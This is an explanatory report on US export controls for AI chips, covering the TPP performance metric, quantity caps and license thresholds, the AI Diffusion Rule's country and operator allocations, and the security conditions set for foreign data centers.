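# Quantity Caps and Security Conditions in AI Chip Export Controls

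## How US chip export licensing works

Export controls are laws that let a government decide which goods, software and technical knowledge leave the country, and who receives them. Since October 2022 the United States has applied special controls to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, and its rival AMD sells fewer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules, which are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

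A government that wants to limit chip exports without banning them can cap the quantity sold. Or it can leave the quantity uncapped and require buyers to meet security conditions, such as guarding the data center or checking who rents the machines. Since 2024, US regulators have written rules of both kinds, and some that combine them. The choice matters because caps and conditions protect against different risks.

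### From listed item to license

According to *Steps for Using the EAR*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an exporter's obligations depend on five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. The exporter first checks the Commerce Control List, which gives each type of controlled product a code. The code is 3A090 for advanced AI chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. Exporters may classify their own products but are responsible for any mistakes. BIS must classify a product if the exporter asks.

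US rules also cover foreign-made goods that are the "direct product" of American technology or software, so it makes little difference that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures Nvidia's chips. A chip covered this way stays covered after someone builds it into a foreign server (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

Whether an item needs a license also depends on its destination. BIS publishes a chart showing which countries each kind of item needs a license for, and it sorts countries into lettered groups. The most important group for chips is Country Group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The chip rules usually treat Macau the same way.

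The recipient or the intended use can also trigger a license requirement, even for an item that is not on the list. BIS can also create a requirement by sending a private letter to a single company. It did so in 2025 for Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, which the companies had designed for China to stay within the published limits. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Chipmakers Confirm New US Export Licensing Approach, Consistent With US-China Framework Agreement* (2025), Nvidia reported that it could not ship $2.5 billion worth of H20s. In July the government assured both companies that it would approve their licenses.

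A seller who needs a license then looks for a license exception, a standing permission to export without applying if the transaction meets stated terms. Exceptions generally do not override the rules on forbidden recipients and uses. If no exception fits, the seller applies to BIS, which consults other departments, including Defense, Energy and State.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes its starting position for reviewing license applications. Under a presumption of approval, the applicant can expect a license unless there is a reason to refuse it; under a presumption of denial, the applicant can expect a refusal; and "case-by-case" review starts with neither presumption. The starting position also affects how many companies apply. When BIS moved some chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced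 Computing Commodities* (2026), it forecast 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval.

Suppose three companies order Nvidia's H200 in December 2026. The first is a cloud company in Shanghai. The seller needs a license, and BIS will review the application case by case if the seller meets a list of requirements. The second is the Shanghai company's subsidiary in Singapore. The seller again needs a license, but BIS applies a presumption of denial, because the parent company is in a D:5 country and the case-by-case policy covers only buyers located in China or Macau. The third is a German manufacturer that wants the chips for its own use in Germany. The seller needs no license, though it might have needed one under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which extended the license requirement to the whole world. BIS never enforced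 that rule, and in November 2026 it replaced the worldwide requirement with narrower ones, as *Controls In The Cloud* (Holland & Knight, 2026) describes.

### Measuring a chip

Whether a chip belongs on the list at all depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, meaning the number of binary digits in each value the chip works on:

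TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Multiplying by bit length puts different number formats on one scale, since a chip typically performs twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in the same time. In the regulation's example, from a copy published by the customs broker Gomsa (2026), a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total counts as two operations. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, its TPP is the highest score.

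The TPP calculation uses the rate for "dense" matrices, in which the chip processes every entry. Nvidia's recent chips can skip some of the work when at least two of every four entries are zero, and the company often advertises this faster "sparse" rate, which does not count toward TPP. The H100 datasheet, reproduced in Manuals+'s *NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPU*, lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity and half that, 1,979 trillion, without. The H100's TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The 16-bit rate is half the 8-bit rate, so it gives the same TPP.

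| Chip | Dense rate (trillion operations per second) | Bit length | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,614.9 | 8 | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 9,000 | 4 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 13,500 | 4 | 54,000 | 223 |

The H100 and H200 figures are for the SXM version, the faster of Nvidia's two versions. AMD lists the MI325X's dense rate directly. For the B200 and B300, Nvidia publishes totals for eight-chip boards of 72,000 and 108,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second, and the table divides these by eight. Nvidia's *DGX B300* page gives the same total for the B300. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists higher figures of 10,000 and 15,000 for a single chip, which would make the TPPs 40,000 and 60,000.

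TPP is a crude measure. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, and memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second to the H100's 3.35, according to Nvidia and the H100 datasheet. This is a real advantage for many AI tasks, but TPP doesn't measure it, so BIS added a memory bandwidth test in its 2026 rule on China. TPP can also overstate improvements. The B300's TPP is 50% higher than the B200's because Nvidia sped up one 4-bit format, partly at the expense of other kinds of arithmetic, so a customer who trains models in 8-bit or 16-bit formats may see much less of a gain.

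The measure also becomes outdated as chips improve. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the dense 16-bit performance of Nvidia's data center chips doubled every 1.43 years. At that pace, a fixed amount of computing power corresponds to half as many new chips about every 17 months.

### Caps, thresholds and conditions

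A regulator can set a numerical limit in three places, one of which is the chip's performance. A TPP of 4,800 puts a chip on the control list, and a TPP of 21,000 marks the upper limit of what BIS will consider for China case by case. The MI325X is 81 points below that upper limit, and the B200 is far above it. Moving such a threshold can have a large effect. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimated that the recent change in US policy shrinks the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. Sales of the H200 to China still need a license, however, so Chinese buyers benefit only to the extent that BIS grants them. A performance threshold also does not limit how many chips a customer can order.

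The number can instead apply to the quantity sold. Under the January 2026 China rule, a seller must certify that its total shipments of a given chip to China and Macau will be no more than half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. The number can also apply to the computing power that a customer may use, whoever owns the chips. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access sets this number at 12 million aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. That is 758 H100s, or 95 servers of eight chips each. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a press estimate of about 750 H100s.

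A quantity cap is a number beyond which BIS refuses further exports, or starts from a presumption of denial, whoever the buyer is. The 50 percent limit on sales to China is a cap because a seller who cannot certify that it is within the limit faces a presumption of denial. A license threshold is a number above which a transaction needs government review, but with no presumption that it will be refused. The 12 million figure is a threshold because BIS reviews applications above it case by case and may approve them. A security condition is a requirement that does not limit quantity. The China rule also includes a security condition: the company that receives the chips, however many it buys, must make "know-your-customer" checks on who its customers are, to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips over a network.

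### What regulators want to prevent

The oldest concern is diversion, the movement of exported chips to a buyer, place or use that the license did not allow. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited credible reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries. BIS expected the armed forces and intelligence services of countries such as China to use advanced AI for planning, logistics, electronic warfare and surveillance.

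An adversary can get much of the same benefit without owning chips. For example, a Chinese company can rent computing power in a third country's data center and train its model there over the internet. The chips stay at the licensed site, so guards and inspectors there would find none missing.

Another danger is theft of model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. BIS reasoned that a model's design is often public or can be reverse engineered, whereas training new weights takes large clusters of advanced chips. A thief who copies the weights therefore skips training, the most expensive step. BIS judged that some risk of theft or diversion remains even with an approved company in an allied country.

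A government or company outside the United States and its allies could also acquire enough computing power to train frontier models without breaking any rule, by buying chips openly, guarding them well, and keeping out every forbidden customer. Security conditions do little to prevent this, because such a buyer meets all of them. BIS wanted the largest training clusters in places with comparatively low risks of diversion or misuse. It acknowledged in the same document that limiting growth elsewhere has drawbacks, because foreign users need large numbers of chips for AI to bring its full economic benefits, and US developers may need to build clusters abroad.

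The last harm is to American buyers. Selling chips abroad may leave too few for US customers, or use factory capacity that would otherwise make newer chips for them. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock, according to a Reuters report in Asia Financial's *TSMC, Korean Firms 'Can Send Chipmaking Tools to China Plants'* (2026). Nvidia said that licensed sales to China would not affect its US customers, and it had already asked TSMC for more chips. The figures show a risk of shortage, but not an actual shortage. Better customer screening at Chinese data centers would not reduce this risk.

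### The controls of 2022 and 2023, and the rules since

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad controls on AI chips for China on October 7, 2022. BIS (2023) said the aim was to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernization and surveillance, including through AI models that help design weapons. The 2022 rule defined a controlled chip by both its speed and its interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. The rule took effect quickly, and BIS told critics that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts for future supercomputers.

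In October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect test, so fast chips with slow connections no longer escaped the controls. It also added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip, to stop buyers from getting around the limit by buying many smaller chips in place of one large one. Three chips with a TPP of 1,600, for example, add up to 4,800. Under the resulting test, a chip falls into the strictest category if it has a TPP of 4,800 or more, or if it has a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of at least 5.92 (Mondaq, *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment*, 2023).

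The 2023 rule also required licenses for exports to dozens of countries besides China, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). BIS would apply a presumption of approval to most of them and a presumption of denial to D:5 countries and Macau. Companies with a parent in those places needed a license wherever they took delivery. Neither rule capped quantities. BIS controlled which chips went to whom and left the number to individual licenses.

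Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the agency as relatively inactive for most of the eighteen months after January 2025. The rules on chips still changed direction several times:

- **October 2, 2024:** BIS opens its validated end user program, which approves buyers in advance, to data centers.
- **December 5, 2024:** The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) extends US controls over foreign-made items.
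- **January 15, 2025:** BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, which combines caps with security conditions.
- **January 16, 2025:** The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) adds checks for companies that manufacture and package chips.
- **April 2025:** BIS restricts sales of the H20 and MI308 to China.
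- **May 13, 2025:** BIS announces that it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, and does not enforce it in the meantime.
- **July 2025:** The government reverses course on the H20 and MI308.
- **January 15, 2026:** BIS allows case-by-case licenses for the H200 and similar chips to China, up to half the US volume.
- **July 2026:** BIS eases its treatment of the United Arab Emirates.
- **November 19, 2026:** The remote-access rule takes effect and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

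## Caps on countries and companies in the AI Diffusion Rule

The 2022 and 2023 controls covered particular destinations because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded that even a few advanced chips could help the armed forces and intelligence services there. In the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, BIS addressed large purchases by buyers everywhere else. It wanted buyers outside a few allied countries to get enough chips to build models less advanced than those at the frontier, but not enough to build the largest training clusters.

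BIS used its new worldwide license requirement to set how much computing power it would approve for each country and company, and called these amounts "allocations". Allocations expressed in TPP were fixed, while those for the largest cloud companies were percentages of the computing power the company owned.

### Three groups of countries

BIS put the United States in a top group with 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. It chose places whose governments had taken steps against diversion and where it expected companies to use advanced AI in the common security interest. A company headquartered in this group could buy any number of chips for use within the group without a license. The company had to certify once that it would not pass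 the chips to outsiders or rent them to outsiders for training the most advanced models. BIS asked to see the certificate only when a buyer's purchases reached 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s.

BIS kept its presumption of denial for the D:5 countries and Macau. All other countries fell into a middle group, and the country caps applied only to them. Harithas (2025) points out in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that this group was very mixed, with India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland alongside Yemen. It also included several NATO members, among them Greece, Portugal, Poland and the three Baltic states. Harithas suspects that BIS also applied an unstated test, favoring countries whose export enforcement resembled its own.

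Like the 2023 rule, the AI Diffusion Rule treated buyers according to both their own location and where their ultimate parent was headquartered. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, give the example of Volvo, a Swedish carmaker whose majority owner is the Chinese company Geely. Volvo would have counted as Chinese, even for a data center in Sweden.

### The country cap and the allowance for small orders

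Each country in the middle group had a single cap of 790 million TPP, or about 49,900 H100s, for 2025 through 2027. BIS would review applications under a presumption of approval until the country reached the cap, and under a "policy of denial" afterwards. A country that used up its cap in 2025 could therefore expect no more licensed chips until 2028, except to replace chips that had gone out of service.

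BIS could raise the cap by up to 100 percent, to 1.58 billion TPP, if the country's government gave assurances that it would protect the chips. No country was on the list for the higher cap when BIS published the rule. An applicant who wanted more than the cap allowed could name the foreign officials BIS should talk to about such assurances.

The rule let any buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP, about 1,700 H100s, each calendar year without a license, unless the buyer or its parent company was based in a D:5 country or Macau. Buyers who wanted more than this threshold could apply for a license. The seller had to ship directly to the buyer, get a signed statement that the buyer was within the limit, and send BIS a copy within 30 days. The allowance applied to the ultimate parent company, so a corporate group could not increase it by creating subsidiaries.

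However, each unrelated buyer had its own allowance, and chips bought under it did not count toward the country cap. Thirty companies buying up to the limit would have received 807 million TPP in one year, more than their country's licensed quota for all three years. Patel and colleagues note that the allowance loosened the rules for many countries in the Middle East and Central Asia, which had previously needed a license for any quantity. They also expected smugglers who buy in small lots to continue much as before, but to leave more records.

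### Caps on approved operators

A data center operator could avoid the country cap by winning approval as a validated end user, which meant accepting a long list of security requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains the effect with a hypothetical company, ABC. Until ABC is approved, every chip that BIS licenses to it counts against the host country's quota. Once approved, ABC has a separate allocation and no longer draws on the country's.

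BIS offered two kinds of approval. A "national" validated end user could be based anywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries, and needed a separate approval for each country where it wanted to build. Its cap in each country started at 633 million TPP in the first quarter of 2025 and rose to 5.064 billion in 2027. The cap rose by 316.5 million TPP a quarter at first, and by 791.25 million a quarter from the second quarter of 2026. The later quarterly increase, for one operator in one country, was slightly larger than the entire country cap for three years.

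Several national operators could build in the same country, each with a full allocation, and one operator could hold approvals in several countries. An operator approved in three countries could have owned 15.2 billion TPP in 2027, or about 960,000 H100s. BIS could limit these totals only by refusing individual approvals.

The other kind, a "universal" validated end user, had to come from the allied group. A single approval let it build data centers anywhere except the D:5 countries and Macau. It could place no more than 25 percent of its computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside the group. A US company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

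### From TPP to chips

BIS seems to have planned the fixed caps in H100s and then converted them to TPP. The cap of 633 million TPP for a national operator in early 2025 is exactly 40,000 times 15,825, and the 2027 cap of 5.064 billion is exactly 320,000 times the same number, which is close to an H100's TPP of 15,832. The table below uses 15,832 TPP for an H100, 36,000 for a B200 and 54,000 for a B300, and rounds the results.

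| Cap | TPP | H100s | B200s | B300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 750 | 500 |
| Country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 | 21,900 | 14,600 |
| Country with government assurances | 1.58 billion | 99,800 | 43,900 | 29,300 |
| National operator, first quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 17,600 | 11,700 |
| National operator, 2027 | 5.064 billion | 320,000 | 140,700 | 93,800 |

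Other estimates of how many of the newest chips the country cap would allow are lower. Harithas calculates 13,192 of Nvidia's GB300s, and Patel and colleagues calculate 13,166. Both results imply a TPP of about 60,000 per chip, the higher of the two figures in use.

A country that fills its cap with B300s instead of H100s gets fewer chips but the same rated computing power. It falls behind buyers without a cap, who can replace each old chip with a faster one. If performance doubles every 1.43 years, as Del Sozzo and colleagues found, a cap of 790 million TPP would allow about a quarter as many new chips at the end of 2027 as at the start of 2025. Harithas uses a longer doubling time of 1.9 years, which would allow about a third as many.

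The B300's higher TPP comes mainly from one 4-bit format. Under a TPP cap, a developer who trains in 8-bit formats might therefore do better to order the older B200, which uses a third less of the quota per chip.

### Fixed amounts and shares

The percentage limits worked quite differently. Take a US company that owns 10 billion TPP, equal to about 632,000 H100s. It can place 5 billion outside the United States. Of that, up to 2.5 billion can go outside the allied group, with at most 700 million in any one country. To use the full 2.5 billion, it has to build in at least four countries. If the company grows, every limit grows with it:

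| Company's total TPP | Most it can place outside the US | Most outside the allied group | Most in one middle-group country | That country's own cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 5 billion | 2.5 billion | 700 million | 790 million |
| 20 billion | 10 billion | 5 billion | 1.4 billion | 790 million |
| 40 billion | 20 billion | 10 billion | 2.8 billion | 790 million |

The company's limit in one country exceeds the country's own cap once the company owns more than about 11.3 billion TPP. That is not especially large by current standards. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers through satellite images and permits, estimates that a single site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1,475,000 H100s, or roughly 23 billion TPP.

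For every chip it placed outside the allied group, a US company had to own at least three inside it, with two or more of those in the United States. Adding chips at home therefore let a company place more abroad. Another billion TPP in Texas, for example, raised its limit in each middle-group country by 70 million. This fits the White House's aim, in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that "we do not offshore this critical technology". The minimums for the United States and the allied group were loose at first. Patel and colleagues expected all the major US cloud companies to keep well over half their chips at home, and safely over 75 percent in the allied group, for the next few years.

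A share of this kind does not limit how much computing power a country hosts. Four US companies with 10 billion TPP each could together have placed 2.8 billion in Malaysia, three and a half times Malaysia's own cap, and a fifth company could have added more. The fixed country cap limited only buyers without approval. The design therefore favored large American companies over local ones, and their advantage would have grown every year.

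Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, treats this position as a strategic feature of the rule. In a January 2025 paper that Longterm Wiki's *RAND Perspectives on AI Safety and Governance* reproduces in part, he describes three aims that seem to compete: keeping the lead in AI, managing security risks, and spreading useful technology. The rule pursued all three by using computing power as leverage, and it put providers from the allied group in a position to lead. On this reading, BIS could allow computing power into the middle group as long as companies from allied countries owned most of it.

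### How BIS chose the numbers

BIS said it capped countries to limit the risk of diversion and to encourage data center operators to apply for approved status. Harithas explains that BIS could not watch every buyer in more than a hundred countries, so it tried to limit diversion by reducing the number of surplus chips that might reach China.

Operators had a strong incentive to seek approval. In the second quarter of 2025, a single approved national operator could hold 949.5 million TPP in a country, more than all the licensed buyers without approval could share there over three years. An operator with large plans had little choice but to accept the security requirements for approval. BIS was using the cap mainly to make buyers accept these conditions, and for that purpose the exact number matters less than the gap between the limits with and without approval.

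BIS said it based the national operators' caps on the size of the cluster developers needed to train the biggest models. It estimated how fast those clusters would grow over three years and set each cap at the size it expected them to have reached about 12 months earlier. An operator at its cap would therefore stay roughly one generation of models behind the leaders. BIS published the caps for all three years so that companies could plan, and left later years open because technology and security needs were changing.

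BIS gave no calculation for the country cap of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. It said only that buyers within the cap could develop any model short of the frontier. This was plausible for the models of the time. Harithas estimates that 50,000 H100s provide more than double the computing power of the roughly 25,000 older A100 chips that trained OpenAI's GPT-4.

### Testing the 12-month lag

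Epoch AI has tracked the largest AI data center in the world since August 2024, and its data can be used to check the forecast behind the company caps. If BIS forecast well, the cap in any quarter should match the size of the largest data center a year earlier. The table compares each cap with the largest data center at the middle of the same quarter one year earlier.

| Quarter | National operator's cap (TPP) | Cap in H100s | Largest data center a year earlier (H100 equivalents) |
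|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Q1 | 633 million | 40,000 | no data |
| 2025 Q2 | 949.5 million | 60,000 | no data |
| 2025 Q3 | 1.266 billion | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| 2025 Q4 | 1.583 billion | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2026 Q1 | 1.899 billion | 120,000 | 100,000 |
| 2026 Q2 | 2.690 billion | 170,000 | 200,000 |
| 2026 Q3 | 3.482 billion | 220,000 | 300,000 |
| 2026 Q4 | 4.273 billion | 270,000 | 370,000 |
| 2027, all year | 5.064 billion | 320,000 | 470,000 in February 2026; 1,475,000 in the latest figures |

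The forecast was close at first. The caps match the record in late 2025 but fall about a quarter below it in the second half of 2026. BIS was also close on the rate of growth. Its schedule rises eightfold between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2027, doubling every eight months, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months.

The cap causes a problem in 2027 because it stays the same all year. The largest data center had already passed 320,000 H100 equivalents by October 2025, so an operator at its cap in December 2027 would be at least 26 months behind, more than twice the lag that BIS intended. BIS planned to review the allocations for later years annually, but the schedule itself had no way to adjust. It could also have been too loose. If the record had stalled at 200,000 in 2025, the caps would have allowed approved operators to overtake it by the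 third quarter of 2026.

The match is less exact than the table suggests. The record moves in jumps, and it doubled from 100,000 to 200,000 on February 17, 2025, two days after the date used for the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) also cautions that developers do not necessarily use a whole data center for one training run. Its estimates of a site's power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. An error of that size would be enough to explain the shortfall in late 2026 but not the gap in 2027.

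The country cap of 49,900 H100s had no schedule of increases. That number was half the size of the largest data center when BIS published the rule, and is now about 3 percent of the size of Colossus 2.

### Counting toward the cap

BIS planned to count chips when it licensed them. An applicant had to attach a purchase order or firm contract for the actual quantity, calculate the total TPP, and file a separate application for each country. The order could depend on BIS granting the license, but BIS would generally approve no more than the quantity ordered. Licenses for these chips would last one year, while most export licenses last four. Requiring an order or contract and limiting licenses to one year made it harder for a company to reserve part of a country's quota for chips it might never buy.

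BIS would then add up the TPP it had licensed to each country since the start of 2025. Chips exported earlier would not count. BIS would show each country's cap and the amount licensed so far on a public dashboard on its website.

The caps limited the "installed base", meaning the chips in place at any one time, so BIS had to subtract chips that owners had lost, damaged, moved or resold. Approved operators had to report such changes twice a year, but the rule described no similar report for ordinary license holders, whose chips made up the country total. Subtracting lost chips also meant that if a buyer smuggled chips to China and reported them lost, the buyer's country would regain the quota to replace them.

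The rule left other points unclear. BIS's introduction described adding up licenses "in a given calendar year", but the regulation itself counted cumulatively from 2025. The rule also didn't make clear how BIS would treat a French company without approved status that wanted to build in Malaysia after Malaysia had reached its cap. One paragraph gave companies from allied countries a presumption of approval, but another applied a policy of denial to exports to Malaysia. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule, so it never had to settle these questions.

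### One quota for every country

The country cap was the same for every country in the middle group, whatever its population, economy or record on smuggling. India and Switzerland could each import 49,900 H100s, which is about one for every 29,000 people in India and one for every 180 in Switzerland. The uniform cap also did little to help BIS limit diversion. A country with weak customs enforcement and few data centers could import as much as one with strong enforcement and a large industry, even though any order that large from such a country should have raised suspicion.

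Countries could not trade quota either. If a small country needed only a tenth of its cap, the rest stayed unused even if a neighbor ran out. A cloud company could get around this by building in another country, since customers can rent computing power across borders. If Singapore reached its cap, the company could apply to build in Indonesia and serve the same customers from there.

Countries with large data center plans would have reached the cap quickly. Epoch AI estimates that one Malaysian campus, DayOne Nusajaya in Johor, grew from about 34,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 to about 280,000 in January 2026. That increase alone is almost five times Malaysia's cap, so under the AI Diffusion Rule, approved operators would have had to own most of those chips.

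BIS set no priority among buyers within a country. It would approve applications until the quota ran out, so a cloud company could take the whole quota before a university or hospital applied. Patel and colleagues calculate that a single cluster of 13,000 GB300s, costing about $1 billion, would use up a country's cap. The host government had no formal say in who received the chips. The dashboard might have given buyers more reason to order early, since they could all watch the remaining quota shrink.

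Companies could have begun racing for quota before they had to comply with the rule. BIS counted exports from January 2025 but did not require compliance until May 15, and Patel and colleagues found it unclear how sellers would report shipments made in between. A company waiting to hear about approved status took a risk if it kept buying during those months. Its purchases would fall under its own much larger allocation if BIS approved it, but if BIS turned it down, it might already have exceeded its yearly allowance for small orders or used up the quota of the country where it was building.

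## Security conditions for foreign data centers

A government can also control chip exports one data center at a time. It reviews an operator's plans for the site and, if satisfied, lets sellers ship chips there without a license for each order. The decision does not depend on the country's other chip imports.

US regulators had a program of this kind long before they controlled AI chips. In June 2007, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the validated end user list through the Federal Register's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007). The list let approved buyers in China receive specified goods without individual licenses, and BIS later opened it to companies in India. By 2024 it included the Chinese chip factories of Samsung, SK Hynix and Intel, and a Boeing plant in Tianjin. The approvals covered goods such as machine tools, chemicals and chipmaking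 equipment. That October, BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) added a branch for data centers.

### The October 2024 program

A data center could qualify if it was in a country where advanced chips needed a license, other than a D:5 country. The operator could apply, or a seller could on its behalf. The operator's government also had to assure the Commerce and State Departments that the technology would be safe there. BIS expected about ten applications.

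Applicants had to tell the US government about their owners, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and any dealings with armed forces or with organizations on US sanctions lists. They had to list their current and potential customers, unless a law prevented it, and explain which chips they wanted, why they needed them, and how much computing power each use would take. They also had to describe the site's guards and monitoring, the rules on which employees could enter or log in, the network design, and a plan to keep Chinese equipment and vendors out of the supply chain. They had to sign a statement agreeing to on-site inspections by US officials.

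The application then went to the End-User Review Committee, which the Commerce Department chairs and which also includes the State, Defense and Energy departments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* sets out the committee's procedure. The committee must be unanimous to approve a company but needs only a majority to remove one. It has 30 days to decide after its members receive the complete application, not counting time spent waiting for more information from the applicant. A department that disagrees with the outcome can appeal to a more senior interagency committee. A company that was not approved could still apply for ordinary licenses.

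Successful applicants received a letter listing the items they could import and the conditions attached. BIS planned to tailor the conditions to the risks of each case. One example it gave was barring anyone who worked for an organization on the Entity List, its list of foreign parties that need a license for US goods.

The October 2024 version set no quantity limit for operators or their host countries. The committee could consider scale, because applicants had to justify the computing power they wanted, and it could presumably have set a limit in an individual letter. One of BIS's examples mentioned a threshold, but it applied to the computing power an operator supplied to countries and organizations of concern, not to the amount it owned.

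Once approved, an operator could use the chips only at its own authorized sites. Moving them elsewhere required separate permission. Every six months, the operator had to report its stock of chips, when they had arrived, what they were used for, who its customers were, and how those customers used the machines. BIS would review records periodically and could inspect a site on request, although the regulation set no minimum number of visits. Operators also had to promptly report any material change in their circumstances. BIS could suspend or revoke an approval, in whole or in part.

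### What Supplement No. 10 required

The October program mostly asked applicants to describe their own security. BIS added fixed standards in the AI Diffusion Rule, listed in the nineteen paragraphs of Supplement No. 10. Operators would have had until January 2026 to meet the most technical standards. The standards never became binding in practice, and BIS removed the data center program in November 2026.

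Several requirements dealt with physical theft of the chips. A site needed either guards on patrol at all hours or perimeter sensors with a response within 15 minutes. Server rooms could not have windows, and parts of the building had to meet a Defense Department construction standard for rooms that hold classified intelligence. The operator and the supplier had to agree on a shipping plan that included vetted carriers, a record of who held the chips at each stage, and a count on arrival. The operator had to report any theft or loss to BIS within 30 days.

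These measures would stop burglars and hijackers but would do little to stop an owner from selling the chips, since the guards work for the owner. BIS relied on twice-yearly chip counts to guard against such sales. For national operators, it also relied on evidence that the chips were still in the country, such as the time signals took to reach nearby servers. Operators also needed procedures to prevent the seizure of chips, though it is hard to see how a company could stop its own government's police from taking them.

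BIS adopted an existing standard, FedRAMP High, to protect against hackers. FedRAMP is the program through which US agencies approve cloud services, and High is its strictest baseline, meant for unclassified data whose loss could do severe or catastrophic harm. It consists of about 400 controls from a National Institute of Standards and Technology catalog, covering matters such as logins, record-keeping, backups and responses to security breaches. BIS added nine more controls from the same catalog, including round-the-clock guards, a security operations center and simulated break-ins at the facility. An outside, FedRAMP-accredited assessor had to certify compliance every year.

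A data center that met this FedRAMP standard would keep out most criminals. But FedRAMP is designed to protect a cloud's customers from outsiders, and it does little to screen the customers themselves. A Chinese military contractor that rented computing power under a false name would get the same protection as any other customer.

Operators that stored the weights of the most advanced models also had to keep them on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave through any connection with access to the weights. If a connection was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, it had to be a narrow interface, such as one that only passes questions to the model and returns answers. For one terabyte of weights, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes per second. A chatbot sending each user 100 tokens (word fragments of about four characters) per second would exceed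 it with about 160 simultaneous users, so almost any commercial service would have needed such an interface.

BIS also required checks on everyone who could enter the data center without an escort. The checks would exclude people on US sanctions lists, and anyone who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of a D:5 country or Macau, or for a company on the Entity List. Someone who had worked for an ordinary Chinese software company could gain access after extra vetting. These checks cover a person's past, so they would miss an engineer with a clean record who takes a bribe or whose relatives come under pressure. Operators were supposed to catch such cases through a separate insider-threat program.

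An attacker can also plant a weakness in equipment before it reaches the site. Operators therefore had to show that they no longer depended on advanced chips or advanced networking equipment from companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, or on equipment that the US telecommunications regulator lists as a security risk. This requirement was narrower than the October program's, which called for a plan to keep out all equipment of Chinese origin. It was more realistic, given how much ordinary hardware comes from China, but it did not cover most power and cooling equipment. It also had a commercial effect, because an operator that wanted approval to buy Nvidia chips in bulk would have had to stop depending on Huawei chips.

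To assess ownership, BIS borrowed the US government's test of foreign ownership, control or influence for companies with classified contracts. Operators had to report shares and debts held by parties in D:5 countries. Companies listed on a stock market in an allied country could leave out stakes below 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower. In a company worth $10 billion, this exempted only stakes below $1 million, or 0.01 percent.

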